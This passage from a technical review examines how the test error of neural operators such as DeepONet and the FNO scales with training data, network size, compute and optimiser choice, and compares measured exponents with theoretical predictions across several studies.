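Training settings also affected the measured exponents. With a fixed learning rate, the error of the larger networks fluctuated as the dataset grew, and a clear power law over a wide range appeared only when Čadež and Kim lowered the rate gradually during training. A depth sweep of neural operators with one fixed learning rate could show the same fluctuations. Whether the exponents of neural operators would also level off at about three layers is unknown, since an operator has to predict a whole function instead of a few numbers.

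## Measured error curves for single equations

The 2021 paper that introduced DeepONet measured how test error changed with the number of training samples, n. The error fell exponentially with n on small training sets and as a power of n on larger ones. A power-law exponent fitted to the exponential part depends on which training set sizes the fit includes, because the slope of an exponential curve on a log-log plot changes with n. If the error halves with every additional 1,000 samples, for instance, the slope is −0.69 at n = 1,000 and −2.8 at n = 4,000.

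A curve of error against the number of training samples, n, also cannot show why the error stops falling when it does. To find the cause, an experiment has to vary the network as well as the data.

### Four equations and four architectures

The 2022 cost-accuracy study by de Hoop and colleagues varied both, for four operators:

| Problem | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | force stirring a viscous fluid in a periodic square | vorticity (local rate of rotation) at time 10 |
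| Helmholtz | wave speed at each point of a square | resulting wave at a fixed frequency |
| Structural mechanics | load along the top edge of a block with a stiff fibre inside | stress throughout the block |
| Advection | profile that jumps between −1 and 1 | the same profile, moved by half a period |

The outputs of the first two problems are smooth. In the third, the stress jumps at the surface of the fibre, and in the fourth the output has all the jumps of the input. Only the advection operator is linear.

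Three of the architectures were PCA-Net, the FNO and a version of DeepONet. This DeepONet's branch network received the same principal coefficients as PCA-Net instead of sensor readings, so the two methods differed only in their output functions. The fourth, PARA-Net, is a single ordinary network that takes the input coefficients and a position y and returns the output at y. It must run 4,096 times to predict a whole vorticity field on a 64 × 64 grid. On every problem it needed at least ten times as much computation to run as the other architectures, without being more accurate.

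The three architectures built from ordinary networks had widths of 16, 64, 128, 256 or 512, and the FNO had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels. The number of training pairs, n, ranged from 312 to 20,000. The test error forms a surface over n and network size, and each error curve is a slice through that surface.

On the Navier–Stokes problem, the FNO had between 1,747 and 445,537 parameters. The published parameter counts for PCA-Net run from 5,680 to 1,705,472, but they match the study's formula for arithmetic operations, not its formula for parameters. The match is exact if PCA-Net has 128 input coefficients and as many output coefficients as its width. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the true parameter counts P are about half as large. For wide networks, P grows roughly as the square of the width, so a slope measured against width is about twice the exponent in P.

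### Error against the number of samples

For Navier–Stokes and Helmholtz, the slopes were close to the Monte Carlo rate, n^(−1/2), for all but the smallest networks. At that rate, increasing the training set from 312 to 20,000 pairs cuts the error by a factor of eight. The FNO generally had the lowest error for a given amount of data.

For structural mechanics and advection, the error generally fell more slowly than n^(−1/2) and levelled out at every network size. The FNO's advection curve was already flat at the smallest training set, so the experiment did not cover the range where more data would have reduced the error.

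DeepONet was an exception on the Helmholtz problem, where its error was well above PCA-Net's. The solution oscillates rapidly, and the functions that the trunk learned did not capture these oscillations as the principal directions of the training outputs do. Across the four problems, between 40 and 70 percent of the trunk's output functions were zero everywhere after training. The trunk could in theory have learned the principal directions. De Hoop and colleagues suspect that training was at fault, partly because adding a third hidden layer to the trunk increased the error.

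A low average error can also include large errors on a few very hard inputs. All four architectures had their largest Helmholtz error on the same wave-speed field, for which the chosen frequency was close to a resonance. Near a resonance, a tiny change in the wave speed causes a very large change in the solution, regardless of the architecture.

When the test inputs for Navier–Stokes and structural mechanics were typically twice as large as the training inputs, the errors were higher and fell more slowly with n.

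### Error against network size

Larger networks often did worse. The table shows where the test error rose with network size, for training sets of 2,500 to 20,000 pairs:

| Problem | PCA-Net | DeepONet | PARA-Net | FNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | for small n | for small n | for small n | no |
| Helmholtz | no | no | no | no |
| Structural mechanics | for every n | for every n | for every n | for smaller n |
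| Advection | slightly, for every n | little or not at all | little or not at all | slightly, for every n |

This is overfitting. The Navier–Stokes results follow the usual pattern, in which more data removes the problem.

A test error far above the training error is also a sign of overfitting, but it can occur even when test error does not grow with network size. On advection, PARA-Net's test error was far above its training error but did not grow with the network, and even the smallest versions generalised badly.

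### What a plateau reveals

A simple model of the error surface is

E ≈ A P^(−a) + B n^(−b) + F.

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. F is the error that neither resource affects, such as error from a coarse grid, inaccurate training outputs or poor optimisation. Real errors need not separate this neatly, but the model is useful for interpreting a plateau.

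If n grows while the network stays the same, the second term vanishes and the error flattens at A P^(−a) + F. If a larger network then lowers this plateau, P was the limit. On the smooth problems, the curves of the smallest networks flattened in this way while those of larger networks kept falling. Likewise, if the error stops improving as the network grows but more data lowers it, n was the limit. A plateau that neither a larger network nor more data lowers suggests that F is the limit.

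Comparing training error with test error helps to show what limits a network's accuracy. A network that does much better on its training pairs than on new ones needs more data or a tighter restriction on its weights. If the two errors are nearly equal, the network already generalises well, and the remaining error comes from its size, the optimiser or the quality of the data. For Navier–Stokes and Helmholtz, the two errors were nearly equal once n was large enough. The training error never reached zero, so better optimisation might have lowered both errors.

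De Hoop and colleagues attribute the plateaus in the other two problems to the limited expressive power of the networks. Their size curves make this doubtful, because larger networks should then have done better on structural mechanics, but the error of three architectures rose with size at every n. A very small exponent b would explain both the plateaus and the rising error. More data would then help so slowly that the curve looked flat over a 64-fold range, and the estimation error would remain large enough for bigger networks to make it worse.

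For advection, judging by the published network sizes, PCA-Net received 200 coefficients, as many as the grid has points, so no input information was lost. A ReLU network can pass a number x through a layer unchanged as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This takes two neurons per number, so a network of width 400 can represent the shift exactly. Yet PCA-Net's error rose slightly with width, up to 512, so training did not find the right weights even though the widest network was large enough to represent the operator.

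### Error against evaluation cost

De Hoop and colleagues fitted power laws for only one architecture, the FNO, and only for its evaluation cost: the number of arithmetic operations needed for one prediction. With n fixed at 10,000, they fitted

test error = C × (evaluation cost)^(−p).

The values of p were 1.129, 0.7254, 0.0926 and 0.0025. These are exponents in the number of operations, which grows at a different rate from the parameter count P. Most of an FNO's operations go into Fourier transforms, which have no trained weights. The number of operations in these transforms is proportional to the number of channels, whereas the number of filter weights is proportional to its square. On the Navier–Stokes problem, going from 2 to 32 channels multiplies P by 255 but the number of operations by only about 24. Since log 24 / log 255 is 0.57, an exponent in the number of operations corresponds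 to one about 0.57 times as large in P.

The last column of the table applies this conversion to each problem, using the cost formula from the study and assuming that the fits cover all five sizes:

| Problem | Exponent in cost | Error reduction from 10 times the cost | Approximate exponent in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 1.129 | 93 percent | 0.65 |
| Helmholtz | 0.7254 | 81 percent | 0.41 |
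| Structural mechanics | 0.0926 | 19 percent | 0.05 |
| Advection | 0.0025 | 0.6 percent | 0.002 |

The two small exponents correspond to almost flat curves. A larger FNO may still be useful for these equations, because the error may have come from something other than network size. The two large exponents were measured over only a 24-fold range of compute, at one value of n. With the data fixed, these curves must eventually flatten too, unless the estimation error is zero.

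### Why smooth outputs help

De Hoop and colleagues presume that the exponents differ because the outputs differ in smoothness. There are two reasons to expect this.

The first is that a few waves describe a smooth function well but a jump badly. A square wave equals −1 on half of its period and 1 on the other half. Keeping only its frequencies up to 12, the number that the FNO retained for advection, leaves a relative error of 18 percent, and doubling the number of frequencies reduces this only by a factor of √2. For a triangle wave, which has kinks but no jumps, the same 12 frequencies leave an error of 1 percent. The cutoff also produces ripples beside each jump, called the Gibbs phenomenon, which appeared in the predictions of PCA-Net and DeepONet. An FNO's nonlinear steps can sharpen edges again, and its typical advection predictions reproduced the jumps, but it overshot where several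 jumps lay close together.

Moving jumps are also hard because a small error in position causes a large L² error. If a network places one jump of the advected profile one grid point too far right, one value in 200 is wrong by 2, and the relative error is 14 percent. As with shocks, the L² error is proportional to the square root of the displacement, so if the error in a jump's position fell at the Monte Carlo rate, the L² error would fall only as n^(−1/4).

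In the stress field, by contrast, the jump is in the same place in every sample because the fibre doesn't move, so the principal directions of the outputs can include it. The jump is therefore a weaker explanation for the slow progress on structural mechanics, although it did harm the FNO, whose predictions oscillated at the fibre's surface after interpolation onto a uniform grid.

The smoothness of the inputs may matter as much as that of the outputs. The random forces in the Navier–Stokes problem have up to three derivatives, the fields used to generate the wave speeds have one, the random loads have half a derivative (a fractional measure of smoothness), and the advection inputs have jumps. Input and output smoothness decline together across the four problems, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

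### The 2026 comparison with classical solvers

Huang and Stuart (2026) returned to these questions in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, four years after working on the earlier study. For each of three problems, they compared a well-matched conventional solver with a modified FNO that has skip connections and a term for the function's local slope.

The first problem was Darcy flow through ground whose conductivity jumps between 1 and 10 in random patches. The network had to predict the pressure, which is continuous but has kinks where the conductivity changes. Huang and Stuart trained one network on four amounts of data and fitted a slope of −0.30. But the slopes between successive points are −0.43, −0.29 and −0.18, so the curve was flattening throughout.

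A power law with a floor fits much better. The third and fourth columns below compare the fitted power law with the curve 0.0042 + B n^(−0.94), with all errors in thousandths:

| Training pairs n | Measured error | Power law | Power law plus floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.18 | 8.79 | 9.19 |
| 2,000 | 6.82 | 7.14 | 6.81 |
| 4,000 | 5.56 | 5.79 | 5.56 |
| 8,000 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| 64,000 | not measured | 2.5 | 4.3 |

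Four points are too few to establish a curve with three adjustable constants. However, the part of the error that more data can reduce could have an exponent three times the fitted one, and the two curves give very different forecasts for 64,000 pairs.

The size of the network did not explain the floor. With n = 8,000, Huang and Stuart increased the retained frequencies, channels and layers together:

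| Highest frequency | Channels | Fourier layers | Approximate filter entries | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 83,000 | 0.01137 |
| 8 | 32 | 5 | 1.5 million | 0.00546 |
| 16 | 64 | 6 | 27 million | 0.00491 |
| 32 | 128 | 7 | 485 million | 0.00470 |

Each step multiplies the number of filter entries by about 18. The corresponding exponents in P are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.015, so the curve is nearly flat by the end.

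Neither more data nor a larger network helped much, so something else probably limited the error. Huang and Stuart suggest the fixed resolution or the optimiser. Both studies of the error floor used a 128 × 128 grid, which locates the edge between two conductivities only to within one cell, and no network can recover the lost detail. In a separate experiment with n = 4,000, networks on grids of 32, 64 and 128 points per side had errors ranging from about 0.1 down to 0.005, which makes the grid a plausible cause. The 2022 study set discretisation error aside, which may no longer be safe for inputs with jumps when errors are below one percent.

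A conventional solver has no comparable floor, because refining its grid keeps reducing the error. For Darcy flow, the solver's error fell roughly as (number of operations)^(−0.55) and the network's as (number of operations)^(−0.60), but the solver needed far fewer operations at any accuracy the network reached. At low to moderate accuracy, the network still ran slightly faster on ordinary processors, and faster by a further factor of about ten on graphics processors, which carry out its large matrix products very efficiently. A standard FNO gave the same overall result.

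The comparison favours the networks because it leaves out the compute needed to train them and to produce the training data. A network trained on 8,000 solver runs saves no compute until it has been used for more than 8,000 queries, even if training itself takes none.

### Errors that accumulate or come from the data

In the second problem, a chaotic two-dimensional fluid, the network learned to advance the flow by one unit of time. It trained on about 10,000 input-output pairs from only 200 simulated flows, so the pairs were far from independent, and n overstates the amount of data. To predict 30 units ahead, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs. The error at first grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which a single error curve does not show. Training on two or three consecutive steps at once slowed this growth but did not stop it.

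The average relative error over the 30 steps was on the order of one percent. The network ran about ten times faster than the conventional solver at comparable accuracy, mainly because it replaced many small time steps with one large one, but it had no clear advantage in the number of operations. The solver's error fell as about the fourth power of the grid spacing, or roughly as the −4/3 power of the amount of computation, so it needed little computation to reach high accuracy, which the tested networks could not reach.

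In the third problem, the network predicted the air pressure on a car's surface from the car's shape. Huang and Stuart trained it on 4,000 designs from DrivAerNet++, a public collection of simulated vehicles. Increasing the number of surface points from 10,000 to 20,000 lowered the error from 13.5 to 12.7 percent, and using 40,000 points lowered it to 12.0 percent.

Errors in the training outputs may be the main limit on accuracy here. These flow simulations correct their answer repeatedly, and stopping early leaves an error. In a test on six cars, a simulation's result after 2,000 corrections on a mesh of 22 million cells differed by 12 percent from its result after 7,000. Huang and Stuart attribute part of the network's error to such variability in the training data. Training on more cars can average out these errors if they are random, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the simulations.

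## Tests of predicted exponents

An upper bound on the test error usually has the form E ≤ C n^(−a), with an unknown constant C. An error that falls faster than n^(−a) is consistent with this bound. Only an error that keeps falling more slowly can refute it, because that error eventually exceeds C n^(−a) for any C. Over a short range of n, a slower fall is only weak evidence against the bound, since the error may start far below it. A measured slope of exactly −a does not show that the bound is sharp, because sharpness concerns the hardest operator in a class and an experiment tests only one operator.

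The experiment also has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Most sample bounds describe the network with the smallest training error, chosen from a class that grows with n at a prescribed rate. Experimenters typically keep the network's size fixed as n grows and stop gradient descent before it reaches a minimum. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that the existing bounds leave out training, and according to *Operator Surrogates* (2026), trained networks do not necessarily achieve the rates that approximation theory allows. A slope shallower than predicted may therefore result from the training, in which case it does not contradict the theorem.

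Finding a power law is also weak support for a theorem that predicts one. Liu and colleagues say that their DeepONet bound for inputs built from b fixed functions matches the power laws in the 2021 DeepONet paper and the 2022 cost-accuracy study, but only the form of the curve matches. Their exponent, 1/(2+b+d₂), is below 1/2 for every b, while the 2022 slopes on smooth problems were close to 1/2. The bound allows those slopes but doesn't predict them for any b.

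### The transformer exponent

Yan and colleagues tested the more specific prediction that the error falls more slowly when the inputs take more numbers to describe. Their transformer, described earlier, stores the true outputs for the centres of balls that cover the inputs. One block of layers scores how close a new input is to each centre, and a second block averages the stored outputs, giving more weight to those from nearer centres.

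The full theorem also covers operators and outputs that are rougher than Lipschitz. Two inputs a distance r apart have outputs at most a multiple of r^γ apart, and the outputs have smoothness β, where γ and β are at most 1 (the Lipschitz case). As before, the inputs have α derivatives and about r^(−b) balls of radius r cover them. The required error ε then sets the size of the network:

- The balls need a radius of about ε^(1/γ), so there are about ε^(−b/γ) of them.
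- Each stored output needs values at about ε^(−d₂/β) positions.
- For nearby centres to dominate, the factor M in the weights exp(−M × distance²) must be of order ε^(−2/γ), apart from a logarithm. A large M magnifies the errors in the distances, so the input grid needs about ε^(−(d₁/α)(1+2/γ)) points.

The number of parameters is roughly the number of balls times the number of output positions times the square of the number of input grid points. So P grows as ε^(−s), where

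s = b/γ + d₂/β + (2d₁/α)(1 + 2/γ).

The approximation error falls as P^(−1/s). Balancing ε² against ε^(−s)/n, as in the earlier covering-number arguments, gives a test error of order n^(−1/(2+s)), up to logarithms. If the inputs are periodic and contain only a fixed, finite set of frequencies, a fixed grid gives the required integrals exactly, so the last term of s disappears.

### Burgers and KdV

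Yan and colleagues tested the prediction on two equations. The first was Burgers' equation with viscosity 0.02, solved up to time 0.05. Each initial condition was a row of b equally spaced bumps, 0.1 wide, with independent random coefficients between −0.25 and 0.25. They compared b = 2 with b = 8.

The second was the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, a model of shallow-water waves. Its solutions include combinations of solitons, solitary waves that keep their shape even after colliding with one another. Each soliton has a speed and a phase, which sets its starting position, so two solitons give b = 4 and four give b = 8. The speeds varied by up to 3 percent and the phases by up to 0.8, on a domain of length 44. The solution at time 1 came from an exact formula.

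The training sets had 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 input functions, each with 8 noise-free output readings for Burgers and 16 for KdV. The transformer's size was fixed. Yan and colleagues trained it five times for every combination of b and n, averaged the logarithms of the squared test errors, and fitted a straight line to the averages. The published exponents, 2.83, 2.51, 2.10 and 1.47, are for the squared error, so the table lists half of each.

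The predicted values follow from the formula for s. All the inputs are infinitely differentiable, so α can be as large as we like and the last term becomes negligible. If the operators and outputs are Lipschitz, s is b + 1 and the predicted exponent is 1/(3 + b).

| Equation | b | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent | Fall in the bound, n = 32 to 1,024 | Fall in the fitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
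| Burgers | 2 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 2.0 times | 135 times |
| Burgers | 8 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 1.4 times | 77 times |
| KdV | 4 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 1.6 times | 38 times |
| KdV | 8 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.4 times | 13 times |

The fitted exponents are 7 to 14 times the predicted ones. This is consistent with the theorem, but the test was easy to pass, because for b = 8 an error that dropped by only 27 percent while the training set grew 32-fold would have matched the predicted exponent. Yan and colleagues treat only the ordering of the slopes as evidence and do not read the fitted values as estimates of the theoretical rate.

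The slopes are steep partly because the solutions depend smoothly on the few parameters that describe the input, which is a much stronger property than the Lipschitz condition the theorem assumes. With exact data, no method can guarantee an error below order n^(−1/b) for every Lipschitz operator on such inputs, but all four fitted exponents are well above 1/b.

Training may have steepened the slopes further. It was limited by the number of epochs (passes through the data), and an epoch of a larger training set contains more updates, so the networks trained on 1,024 functions could take more gradient steps as well as see more data. The network was also much larger than the one in the theorem. For b = 2, the theorem's network grows as n^(0.6), which gives about 64 parameters at n = 1,024 if we ignore constants, while the two blocks of the real transformer have roughly 590,000 weights.

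For both equations, the error fell more slowly when b was larger, as predicted, but the exponents dropped by less than the formula predicts. Going from b = 2 to b = 8 should cut the Burgers exponent by 55 percent, but the fitted exponent dropped by 11 percent. For KdV, the predicted drop is 36 percent and the measured drop is 30 percent.

A possible reason is that the Burgers problem is easier than b suggests. By time 0.05 a bump has moved by at most about 0.06 and viscosity has spread it by about 0.04, while the centres of the eight bumps are 0.125 apart, so the solution near each bump depends mainly on that bump and its neighbours. In the KdV problem, by contrast, the four solitons start spread over about 18 units with the fastest at the back. By time 1 they span only about 6 units, so all eight parameters affect the same part of the output. The KdV families also differ in the speeds of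 their solitons, and with only two values of b per equation, the experiment cannot separate such effects from that of the dimension itself.

### Holomorphic operators and optimal control

Adcock, Dexter and Moraga (2024) found a closer match between prediction and measurement in *Optimal deep learning of holomorphic operators between Banach spaces*. They tested the rate n^(−(1/p−1/2)), given earlier for holomorphic operators and exact data. For a diffusion equation of the Darcy type, p is close to 2/3, so the predicted rate is close to n^(−1).

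Adcock and colleagues removed several other sources of error. They described each input exactly with four or eight parameters, so the encoder lost no information, and they measured the error on the same finite-element grid that produced the data. They trained fully connected networks for up to 60,000 epochs with a gradually decreasing learning rate. The error of the best networks fell roughly as n^(−1). Networks with smooth or nearly smooth activation functions (tanh and ELU) generally did better than ReLU networks of similar size.

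Going from four parameters to eight made little difference here, whereas more parameters slowed learning in both of Yan and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible. When p is 2/3, the influence of the j-th parameter falls roughly as j^(−3/2), so the fifth parameter has about 9 percent of the influence of the first, and the eighth about 4 percent. In the Burgers experiment, by contrast, all the bumps had the same range of heights.

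The match with n^(−1) still does not show that the rate is sharp for this equation. Adcock and colleagues compared the curves with a reference line and singled out the best of several architectures. Also, the error in learning a holomorphic operator with only four or eight input parameters can eventually fall faster than any power of 1/n, so a slope of −1 must describe an intermediate range of n or a limit set by the training.

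Adcock and colleagues found similar slopes for the Navier–Stokes–Brinkman equations, which describe viscous flow through a porous material, and for the Boussinesq equations, in which temperature differences drive the flow. They conjectured that these solution operators are holomorphic in the required sense, but nobody had proved it. A slope near −1 is only indirect evidence, since other kinds of operator can produce it.

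Xu, Han and Lai (2025), in *Self-Supervised Amortized Neural Operators for Optimal Control*, tested a prediction of a different kind. Their operator takes a starting state and an environment, such as a layout of obstacles, to the cheapest way of steering through it. The network learns without solved examples: a simulation works out the cost of each control that the network proposes, and training reduces that cost. If d numbers describe the starting states, k numbers describe the environments and the best control has r derivatives, the excess cost falls at least as fast as

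n^(−r/(d+k+2r)),

up to logarithms. With d = 2, k = 4 and r = 2, the exponent is 0.2.

The experiments did not cleanly reproduce the predicted exponent, but the error fell more slowly as the intrinsic dimension rose. An exact match would have been surprising. The proof assumes that the cost changes at most in proportion to the error in the control, but near the minimum of a smooth cost, the excess cost grows only as the square of that error. The true exponent could therefore be up to twice the predicted one.

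### A test in the number of parameters

*Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators* (Hao, 2026) compares a predicted exponent in the parameter count P with results from trained FNOs. Hao measures error in a Sobolev norm, which includes errors in the output function's slope as well as its values. Under Hao's theorem, a network with about ε^(−d/s) parameters can approximate a Lipschitz operator to within ε when the inputs have s square-integrable derivatives on a d-dimensional domain, so the error would fall as P^(−s/d). For Burgers' equation, s and d are both 1, which gives a benchmark exponent of 1.

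The proof of this theorem has a gap. It describes each input by about ε^(−d/s) coefficients and then assumes that the network size needed to approximate a Lipschitz function of these coefficients does not depend on their number, when in general it grows exponentially with that number. The conclusion also conflicts with the lower bound of Lanthaler and Stuart, which applies to ReLU networks that first reduce the input to a finite list. Hao argues that restricting the inputs to a compact, bounded set removes the conflict, but the hard examples in the lower bound are already defined on such sets. A power law for Burgers' equation is still plausible because its solution operator has much more structure, but the proof does not establish that the exponent is 1.

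Hao trained FNOs of eight sizes, from 11,633 to 4,277,377 parameters, all with four Fourier layers. Each model trained for 200 epochs on 256 input-output pairs, with viscosity 0.01 and a constant learning rate. Hao repeated each size with five random seeds and recorded each run's lowest test loss. The fitted exponent was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.45, which excludes 1.

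The loss appears to be the squared norm, because Hao reports losses of a few times 10^(−7) alongside relative errors of order 10^(−3), which are consistent only if the error is the square root of the loss. If so, the exponent for the unsquared error is about 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), even further from the benchmark. The interval comes from resampling the seeds, so it doesn't account for the chance that the curve isn't a power law. The error was nearly flat over the four smallest models and fell clearly only for the two largest. Repeating the sweep on a grid of 64 points instead of 256 gave a similar exponent, so the spatial resolution did not cause the shallow slope.

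Late in training, the large networks became unstable. Hao counted a run as unstable if its test loss jumped more than tenfold between evaluations. None of the runs of the two smallest models were unstable, but four of the five runs of each of the two largest were. The lowest loss during training decreased with size, but the loss at the final epoch rose for the largest models.

The length of training limited the accuracy. After 200 epochs, the lowest loss of the model with 1.8 million parameters averaged 3.6 × 10^(−7). In a run of 1,000 epochs, the lowest loss fell to about 10^(−9), although the loss occasionally spiked to as much as 10^(−4). Training five times as long thus reduced the minimum unsquared error by a factor of about 20, whereas using 368 times as many parameters reduced it by a factor of 2. Neither the network size nor the 256 training pairs can explain the error that longer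 training removed, so we can infer little about approximation from the shallow slope.

The table collects the direct tests, with exponents for the unsquared error except in the control problem, where they refer to the excess cost:

| Test | Increased | Predicted exponent | Observed exponent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, Burgers | n | 0.20 for b = 2, 0.09 for b = 8 | 1.42 and 1.26 | The bound is very easy to satisfy |
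| Yan and colleagues, KdV | n | 0.14 for b = 4, 0.09 for b = 8 | 1.05 and 0.74 | The bound is very easy to satisfy |
| Adcock and colleagues, diffusion | n | about 1 | about 1 for the best networks | Few input parameters, no fitted slope |
| Adcock and colleagues, two fluid problems | n | none proved | about 1 | Holomorphy is only a conjecture |
| Xu and colleagues, control | n | r/(d+k+2r) | no clean match, lower in higher dimension | The proof may underestimate the rate |
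| Hao, Burgers | P | 1 | 0.10 | Flawed benchmark, incomplete training |

### How the optimiser changes an exponent

The theorem of Adcock and colleagues for partly hand-built networks has an explicit term for optimisation error. If the training loss, an average of squared errors, is within τ² of its minimum, the error bound increases by a multiple of τ. If τ stays constant, the error curve eventually flattens. If larger networks are harder to train, τ grows with P, and the error can rise even though the approximation error falls. If networks trained on more samples receive more updates, τ may shrink as n grows, making the slope in n steeper.

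In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured this effect using random-feature regression, in which the first layer of a network keeps its random initial weights and only the last layer is trained. The best fit is known in this setting because finding the best last layer is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution. They varied the number of neurons from 25 to 5,000 and ran gradient descent for 2,000 steps.

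When the covariance eigenvalues of the inputs fell as j^(−2), the error fell with an exponent of 0.16 for the direct solution and 0.06 for gradient descent. (The published values, for the squared error, are 0.31 and 0.12.) When the eigenvalues fell as j^(−3), the exponents were 0.10 and 0.007. In each comparison, both methods used the same network, data and target function.

Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the inputs vary little. Suppose a linear operator multiplies the j-th wave of the input by an unknown factor. If the wave has variance λ_j and the step size is η, the fraction of the error in that factor that remains after T steps is

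(1 − ηλ_j)^T.

With the variances of the usual Burgers inputs, η = 1.5 and T = 2,000 steps, practically no error remains for waves with up to three periods, but 16 percent remains for five periods and 89 percent for ten. A larger network may be able to represent the ten-period wave correctly, but 2,000 steps are too few to learn it, so the additional parameters hardly reduce the error and the curve of error against P flattens.

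An optimiser that rescales the gradient can learn all directions at more similar speeds. Ramani and Jain tested one, a simplified version of Muon, also for 2,000 steps. For eigenvalues falling as j^(−2), its exponent was 0.15, nearly as good as the direct solution's.

The gap is partly due to limited training time. With eigenvalues falling as j^(−2) and 5,000 neurons, the squared error of gradient descent was still about 86 percent above the best achievable value. Ramani and Jain therefore describe their exponents as results for a finite training budget. The gradient descent curves also fitted a power law less well, with an R² of 0.81 for j^(−2) and 0.25 for j^(−3), compared with at least 0.98 for the direct solution. These effects may differ in size in a neural operator, where all the layers learn.

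Earlier operator studies show signs of the same problem. In the 2022 cost-accuracy study, training errors stayed above zero even on the smooth problems, and on the advection problem, training did not reach an exact solution that the widest PCA-Net could represent. A nonzero training error can also come from a network that is too small. But if longer training or a different optimiser lowers the training error at the same P and n, at least part of it was optimisation error.

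Optimisation error is also a familiar problem in physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of matching solved examples. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes it as sometimes the largest part of the total error. Adam, the optimiser in most of the experiments above, works well early in training, but methods that also use the curvature of the loss often do better later.

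### Choices in fitting the slope

Even with the same trained networks, different ways of fitting the line give different exponents. The range of sizes matters when the points do not lie on a straight line. Hao gives the mean loss for six of the eight models. Refitting these points, and halving the result to get the exponent for the unsquared error, gives:

| Models in the fit | Exponent in P |
|---|---|
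| All six | 0.10 |
| All but the largest | 0.06 |
| The three smallest | 0.06 |
| The three largest | 0.26 |

Leaving out a single model thus lowers the exponent by more than a third. In the ordinary regression experiments of Čadež and Kim, the power law was clearest up to 28,672 training images and broke down beyond that, so the fitted exponent depends on how many larger training sets the fit includes. Conversely, fitting over a short range can make a curved law look straight.

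An error floor F makes the slope shallower. If E = B n^(−a) + F, the slope at any point of the log-log plot is

−a(1 − F/E),

so when the floor accounts for half of the error, the apparent exponent is a/2. Subtracting the floor corrects this only if its value is known. Suppose the error falls from 0.020 to 0.015 when n doubles. Without a floor the exponent is 0.42. With a floor of 0.005 it is 0.58, and with a floor of 0.010 it is 1. To determine F from the data, the measurements must extend to sizes at which the curve has nearly levelled off.

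Using the final epoch can reverse the trend. Between the smallest and largest models in Hao's sweep, the best-epoch losses give an exponent of 0.12. If one of the five runs of the largest model ended during a spike that raised its loss a hundredfold, the arithmetic mean of the five losses would rise by a factor of about 21, and the exponent would drop to −0.14, as if larger networks were worse. Averaging the logarithms instead, as Yan and colleagues did, would raise the mean by a factor of only 2.5 and leave an exponent of 0.04.

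Choosing the best epoch avoids the spikes but biases the result if the epoch is chosen on the test set, as it was in Hao's fit. The minimum of a strongly fluctuating curve lies further below its typical value than the minimum of a smooth one. Since the largest networks fluctuated most, this choice lowers their reported error the most and steepens the slope. Yan and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest error on separate validation data and then measured that network's test error.

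## Models trained on many equations

All the rates and measurements so far concern networks that learn a single operator. Changing the viscosity in Burgers' equation changes the operator, so such a network needs new training data for every viscosity. Many recent models are instead trained on a family of operators, in the hope that a new member of the family will need little or no extra data.

### Three sample counts

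A description α selects an operator G[α] from the family. In Darcy flow, for example, α can be the conductivity of the ground and the input u the source of water, and G[α](u) is then the pressure. In *Generalization Bounds and Statistical Guarantees for Multi-Task and Multiple Operator Learning*, Weihs and Schaeffer also allow α to be a formula, a task label or a description in words. The network has to predict G[α](u) for descriptions and inputs that did not occur in training.

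To build the training data, we draw n_α operators, n_u input functions for each operator, and n_y output points for each solution. This takes n_α × n_u solver runs and gives n_α × n_u × n_y solution values.

The Multiple Neural Operators (MNO) architecture extends DeepONet with a third group of subnetworks, which receive α:

Ĝ[α](u)(y) = Σ_p Σ_k l_p(α) b_pk(u) t_pk(y).

### Approximating a family

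In a follow-up paper, *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning*, Weihs and Schaeffer bound the network size needed for Lipschitz families. In these families, the descriptions α, inputs u and outputs are all bounded Lipschitz functions, and the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in α or u.

Their network works like a large lookup table. It stores the true outputs for a grid of reference operators, reference inputs and output points, and for a new α and u it takes a weighted average of the stored values. If d is the larger of the dimensions of the domains of α and u, the number of parameters P needed for accuracy ε satisfies

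log P ≈ C ε^(−d) log(1/ε),

so the approximation error falls as (log P / log log P)^(−1/d). The DeepONet bound for a single Lipschitz operator has the same form.

An earlier proof for MNO gave a far slower rate, with log log P in place of log P, because it added up the errors of all the reference operators. For example, if ε = 0.1, the domains are one-dimensional and constants are ignored, there are 10 sensors for α and 10^10 reference operators. In the earlier proof, each reference operator then had to be accurate to about 10^(−11), which takes about 10^11 sensors for u. The new proof uses the fact that the weights l_p(α) sum to about 1, so errors of 0.1 have a weighted average of about 0.1, and 10 sensors for u are enough.

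Weihs and Schaeffer's conclusion that learning a family of operators is no harder than learning one holds for the rate but not for the constant. In the example, the table needs 10^10 reference inputs for each of 10^10 reference operators, so log P roughly doubles. At a fixed P, this makes the error bound about twice as large for d = 1 and 41 percent larger for d = 2.

A simpler design feeds the sensor readings of α and u together into the branch network of an ordinary DeepONet. It has the same rate as MNO, so the theory gives no reason to prefer MNO, although MNO did markedly better in earlier experiments.

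For some families of operators, log P must grow at least as a power of 1/ε with either kind of network. One example is the family G[α](u) = F(α)φ, whose operators do not depend on their input u. Here φ is a fixed output function and F is a functional that is hard to approximate. Any network that approximates this family also approximates F, which requires P to grow at this rate.

### The number of operators limits the rate

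The sample bound comes from the same covering-number argument as for a single operator. Leaving out minor terms, it reads

E² ≤ C [ε² + (σ²/(n_u n_y) + β²) log N / n_α],

where σ is the noise level, β bounds the outputs and N is the covering number of the network class. More inputs per operator and more output points only average out noise. Only the number of operators reduces the β² term, and balancing the terms gives a test error of order

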